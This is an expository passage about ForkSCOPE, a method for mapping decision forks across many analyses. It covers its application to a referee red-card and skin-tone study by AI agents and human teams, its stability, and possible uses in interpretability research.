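They tried it on a question that 29 research teams had already made famous by disagreeing about it, which is whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Their sample had 204 analyses by AI agents and 19 by human teams. ForkSCOPE found 317 forks with 777 options between them. Most were rare, so Balaji and colleagues looked for forks that many analyses reached and that really divided them. If a share $q_k$ of the analyses takes option $k$, the effective number of options is

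$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_k q_k^2}$$

An even split between two options gives an effective number of 2, and a 90 to 10 split gives 1.2. Seventeen forks counted as pivotal, meaning that at least a quarter of the analyses reached each one and its effective number was above 1.5.

Many of these choices would have been easy to miss. An earlier project had sorted the agents' decisions with a fixed list, but that list had no counterpart for 60% of the most common decision points in ForkSCOPE's map. The prose of the reports alone revealed only about 64% of the decisions in the AI agents' code and 53% of those in the human teams' code.

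Some of the forks that seemed to matter most were about case selection. For example, how an analysis handled players without a skin-tone rating was among the three forks most closely linked to its verdict (p = 0.037). Balaji and colleagues scored 36 forks, so this link would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction. They also warn that it is only observational, because analysts who make one choice tend to make certain others.

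The map is somewhat unstable. Repeating the grouping step on identical input produced between about 281 and 317 forks. The forks that many analyses reached were much more stable, and all 40 that more than 10 analyses had reached in one build reappeared in another.

Nobody seems to have used ForkSCOPE on interpretability research yet. A researcher could ask a few hundred agents to design a tracing study for the same model and question, then see where they disagree about which facts to include. That would give her a better list of options for a multiverse analysis or a registration, but she would still have to decide which options are defensible. Agents built on one model may also share its tendencies, which could have affected all 204 AI analyses in this sample. A choice they all agree on therefore isn't necessarily safe.
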